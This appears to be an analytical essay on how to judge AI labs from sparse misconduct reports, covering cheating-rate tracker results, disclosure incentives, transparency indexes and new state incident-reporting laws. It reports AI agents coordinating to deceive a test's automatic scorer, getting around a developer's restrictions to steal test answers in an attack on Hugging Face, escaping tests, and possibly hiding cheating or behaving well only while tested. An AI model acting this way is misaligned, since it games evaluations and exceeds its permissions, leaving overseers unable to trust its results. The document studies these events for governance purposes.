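Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, although *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that both labs had breaches on their public records by August. xAI had no reported breach of this kind, and its model came second from last. Anyone who used the breaches reported by August to guess which labs' agents cheat least would have got the order nearly backwards.

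The comparison is relevant because the Hugging Face attack was a case of cheating. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. But Gray Swan's November results for OpenAI cover newer models, and the company had had four months to work on the problem. A low score in December doesn't mean the earlier models would have scored low too, or that the reports about them were unfair.

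The scores also vary a lot within a lab. Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider gap than that between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. So which model a lab submits, or how recent it is, can matter more than which lab built it. Small differences also mean little because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the 8.0% of Google's best model.

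Other tests put the labs in a different order. On indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it would help if other testers repeated the comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute has at least confirmed that the problem is widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

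Treating all models the same doesn't guarantee that their misconduct is equally likely to be detected, either. A more capable agent may be better at hiding its cheating from the people who score it, or at recognising a test and behaving well until it ends. Both abilities would make the strongest models, which tend to come from the most closely watched labs, look better behaved than they are.

Above all, the tracker measures models, not the conduct of a lab's staff. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known about the German wiki for many months before the public did. If so, no test of a model could have revealed the staff's silence, nor could one reveal a threat to take back a former employee's equity. A low cheating rate suggests that a lab worked hard on how its agents behave, but managers might do that only because customers won't pay for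 agents that cheat.

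## How should a quiet lab be judged against a much-reported one?

Few people who have to judge a lab can test its models or question its staff. A researcher with two job offers may find many adverse reports about one lab and almost none about the other, with no reliable figures for how closely anyone was watching either. They need a policy for interpreting the lack of reports. Four policies are common, and each relies on a different assumption about r_B and r_G, the chances that at least one adverse report appears about a badly run lab and a well-run lab, respectively.

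### Four policies towards silence

One policy is to give a quiet lab a little credit, as Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind in 2024. This assumes that misconduct is reported somewhat more often at badly run labs (r_B) than at well-run ones (r_G). When that is true, giving no credit is an error, and keeping the credit small limits the damage if the reader has misjudged how much outsiders can see. The policy fails when a reader gives every quiet lab the same credit, because a quiet lab deserves a good deal if it is closely watched but almost none if nobody watches it. It also fails if well-run labs publish their own faults so often that r_G exceeds r_B.

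A stricter reader gives silence no weight and judges the lab by what has come out about similar labs. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, came close to this view at the end of July 2026, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers didn't necessarily mean that nothing similar had happened. Within two months, Meta and Google both confirmed breaches. Giving silence no weight means treating r_B and r_G as equal, which is reasonable for a reader who can't estimate either. But it ignores good evidence about famous labs, whose misconduct the press would probably have reported. The comparison with similar labs is also biased towards those that confessed or were caught.

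Other judges count missing information against a lab. This makes sense if well-run labs publish so much more about themselves that r_G is higher than r_B, and it gives quiet labs a reason to publish. The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies this way, though it admits that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It also cautions that Chinese labs may make few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels. Chinese rules require DeepSeek to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, but those reports don't improve its reputation abroad. Counting silence against a lab works better for missing documents than for missing scandals, because any lab can choose to publish a whistleblowing policy, while a well-run lab may have no scandal to disclose.

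The most cautious policy is to withhold judgement until someone has looked, because r_B and r_G are unknown until then. The discovery of OpenAI's agents on a German wiki supports this policy. According to TNW, a technology news site, researchers found the activity in late August by searching the open web for signs of misbehaving agents, without a tip-off or an audit of OpenAI. The activity had begun in May and went unreported for three months because nobody outside had searched. But many decisions can't wait for a search. Someone who must accept or refuse a job this week has to act on some probability, and if they ignore the silence, they have to judge the lab by similar ones. Under this policy, a lab could also avoid judgement indefinitely by keeping inspectors out.

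A reader can sensibly judge the same lab differently on different questions. Mistral could publish its whistleblowing policy and hasn't, which counts against it. The lack of reported retaliation there deserves very little credit, because few outsiders would have heard of any. The best available guide to the chance that its models have escaped from a test is the record of other labs that run such tests.

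### Missing information in published ratings

Raters have to decide how to score missing information, and the Future of Life Institute handled it in several ways in its summer 2026 index. One of its standards for whistleblowing policies is a promise to acknowledge each report in writing within seven days. OpenAI got ten points out of ten for this, and the other eight companies got zero. Some of those eight may reply just as quickly but hadn't told the Institute or the public.

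The Institute's reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies' actual treatment of staff who speak up. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese lab Z.ai, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three failed the governance section. Alibaba got a D- despite a known case of retaliation, in which it dismissed an employee after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. It may have scored slightly higher than the other three because it has a code of ethics that forbids retaliation.

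Elsewhere in the index, silence helps a company, because harm that nobody reports can't lower its grade. One item lists publicly reported harm from each company's products, and documented cases pulled down the grades of some companies whose models had done well in safety tests. The only incident listed for Mistral was a theft of its code by hackers, though it still failed that section after poor results in the safety tests. The Institute left out some questions, including how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies so rarely publish the answers.

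*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, covers only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough. One indicator is how far a model's training data overlapped with the material later used to test it. Overlap can inflate a model's results, much as seeing the questions before an exam would inflate a student's. No company disclosed the overlap adequately, so all 13 got zero on that indicator, which is a fair verdict on the industry but doesn't help anyone choose between the companies.

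Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although the researchers had also made the indicators harder. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74%. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect an unwillingness to fill in a long form. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, but these scores don't show which company is more honest. A company that had many security incidents and published them all would earn the point for disclosing incidents.

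### How blame affects disclosure

Public judgements also change what labs do next. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 7 August, two days after Meta confirmed its breach. She said she appreciated that Meta had shared its findings, then asked 18 questions, including whether any Meta model had done something similar before and, if so, why the company had kept quiet about it. The questions were reasonable, but Google, which had known about its own breaches since late July, received no such letter because nobody in the Senate knew about them.

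A lab that discovers a fault can weigh the cost of admitting it (D) against the cost if outsiders expose it later (E). If q is the chance of exposure, silence is cheaper when:

q × E < D

Suppose a lab loses 10 units of reputation if it admits misconduct and 30 if it is exposed. It then expects to lose less by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. A famous lab with a 50% chance of exposure therefore does better to confess, but an obscure lab with a 10% chance does not. To change that, the obscure lab's critics would have to raise the loss from exposure above 100 units or cut the loss from an admission below 3. Giving labs credit for silence discourages confession further, because a lab that confesses loses that credit too.

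Wan and colleagues found that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle of their transparency index. They suspect that these companies disclose enough to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from being very open.

Protecting people who report problems can encourage reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe an American system through which pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI labs would join one readily, because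 the labs compete fiercely and already hesitate to share technical details.

Leniency also makes more sense for incidents than for misconduct. Other labs can learn from an honest account of how a model escaped, and the staff involved may have done nothing worse than set up a test badly. Other labs can learn much less from an executive who admits to deceiving staff, and the people deceived are still owed some redress.

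### The case for compulsory disclosure

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, published two days after researchers revealed the wiki activity, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that labs should no longer decide for themselves whether to disclose rogue activity by their AI systems. OpenAI internet addresses had appeared on the wiki on 21 and 22 June, just before the agents stopped posting. Mowshowitz concluded that the company had known about the activity more than two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not mention the wiki in its technical report or in its August reply to a letter from Congress, although he thought one question in the letter clearly asked about such activity. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers, doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity.

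The visits are good evidence that someone at OpenAI had seen the wiki, but not that OpenAI's leaders understood what was happening on it. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials learned of the activity weeks before the story broke, so they could have learned of it well after June.

The argument for a legal duty to disclose holds even if labs act in good faith, though, because a company can sincerely put an event in the wrong category, and a duty would leave it less room to do so. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face attack went through its process for security incidents.

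Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI a "final warning" to disclose anything else it knew, because he would be far angrier if a journalist or researcher found it later. In terms of the formula, he was trying to make exposure much worse for OpenAI than an admission.

Representative Pat Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) had argued in July that good governance should make rapid disclosure more likely.

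Compulsory disclosure takes time from staff who may still be dealing with an emergency. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that a lab could send a short notice at once and the details later. They also warn that if only labs that run risk assessments have anything to report, labs will run fewer or worse ones, so the law should set a minimum standard for testing.

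A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could also help attackers. Labs could avoid this by reporting to the government in confidence, but the public would still be uninformed, which is what angered Mowshowitz.

Trivial reports are harder to deal with. AI agents break small rules all the time, and Wei and Heim caution that a low threshold can swamp the people who read the reports. But a high threshold can exclude cases that matter. Some American states used to exempt companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole. Nobody yet knows which small failures by AI agents lead to large ones. The agents on the wiki were working on harmless web searches, so a lab that screened out trivial cases might well have left them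 out.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
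- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
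| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without companies' names | A yearly report from the office |

Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack may not have met this definition. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions to steal the answers to a test, which arguably counts as deceiving the company. OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real business. But it would be hard to prove that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so these laws may not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI incident of the year. Even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary.

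The laws will make a particular lab's silence only slightly more informative to the public. If California announced that labs had reported six incidents last year, readers would know that the public record was incomplete, but not which labs' incidents were missing from it. Officials would know more, and a lab that hid an incident from them would risk a fine.

Regulation has had some effect on what labs say about their procedures. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute index found no information on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI reported serious incidents. By summer 2026, Anthropic had described how it would identify such incidents and meet the deadlines in Californian and European law, but OpenAI told the Institute it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

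The reporting duties cover incidents, not misconduct, so a lab doesn't have to report that it broke a promise to its researchers or made departing staff sign a secret agreement. Other parts of SB 53 address some misconduct by forbidding misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protecting certain whistleblowers and allowing fines of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI's exit agreements would probably have fallen outside all of these rules.

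From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year. Auditors will check whether a lab has followed its safety framework even if nobody has complained, so a clean result will mean that someone looked for broken commitments and found none. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cautioned that audits will matter only if the state enforces them rigorously. Labs could also make audits easier to pass by writing vague frameworks. According to Wei and Heim, when American rules on reporting car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that faults were defects or related to safety. One later recalled its cars for a fault it had denied. The audits apply only to large developers, so a small, quiet lab may stay as hard to judge as before.

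### A worked comparison

Suppose a reader wants to compare two invented labs over the past two years. Fenwick is small and has no adverse reports. Marlow is famous, and newspapers have run five stories accusing it of breaking promises. Two of the stories concern the same promise and another is false, which leaves three broken promises.

The reader assumes that a well-run lab breaks 5% of its promises and a badly run lab breaks 25%. Based on similar labs, they start with a 40% to 60% probability that each lab is well run. Fenwick made 10 promises and Marlow made 40. The reader thinks a broken promise has a 5% to 20% chance of becoming public at Fenwick and a 40% to 60% chance at Marlow.

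The absence of reported misconduct at Fenwick multiplies the odds that it is well run by only 1.1 to 1.5, because even a badly run Fenwick would have broken just two or three promises on average, and outsiders would probably have missed them. The probability that Fenwick is well run is then between 42% and 69%.

How bad Marlow's record looks depends heavily on how much of it outsiders see. If they learn of 40% of its broken promises, three reports suggest that it broke seven or eight, close to the ten expected of a badly run lab of its size. If they learn of 60%, it probably broke about five, which fits a well-run lab about as well as a badly run one. The reader's probability that Marlow is well run is now between 11% and 61%, so at this point Fenwick looks better.

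Marlow is large enough to need an independent audit. The auditors check 20 randomly chosen internal safety procedures that outsiders never see. The reader assumes that each kind of lab neglects procedures as often as it breaks promises, and that the auditors recognise 90% of lapses. They find one lapse, a result about ten times as likely at a well-run lab as at a badly run one.

| | Fenwick | Marlow |
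|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that the lab is well run | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Promises made | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that a broken promise becomes public | 5–20% | 40–60% |
| Broken promises reported | 0 | 3 |
| Probability after the public record | 42–69% | 11–61% |
| Audit | None | 1 lapse in 20 |
| Final probability | 42–69% | 57–94% |

The final ranges overlap only because the reader is unsure where to start. Whatever starting point they use for both labs, Marlow comes out ahead, despite its three broken promises. But if the auditors would recognise only half of all lapses, the same result would leave Marlow at 16% to 71%, and the reader couldn't say which lab was better.

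Nobody has asked Fenwick to have an audit, so the lack of one doesn't count against it. If auditors had offered one and Fenwick had refused, and badly run labs refuse twice as often as well-run ones, the probability that it was well run would drop to between 27% and 53%. If it accepted and the same competent auditors found no lapses in 20 procedures, the odds that it was well run would rise by a factor of about 65, compared with at most 1.5 for two years of silence.
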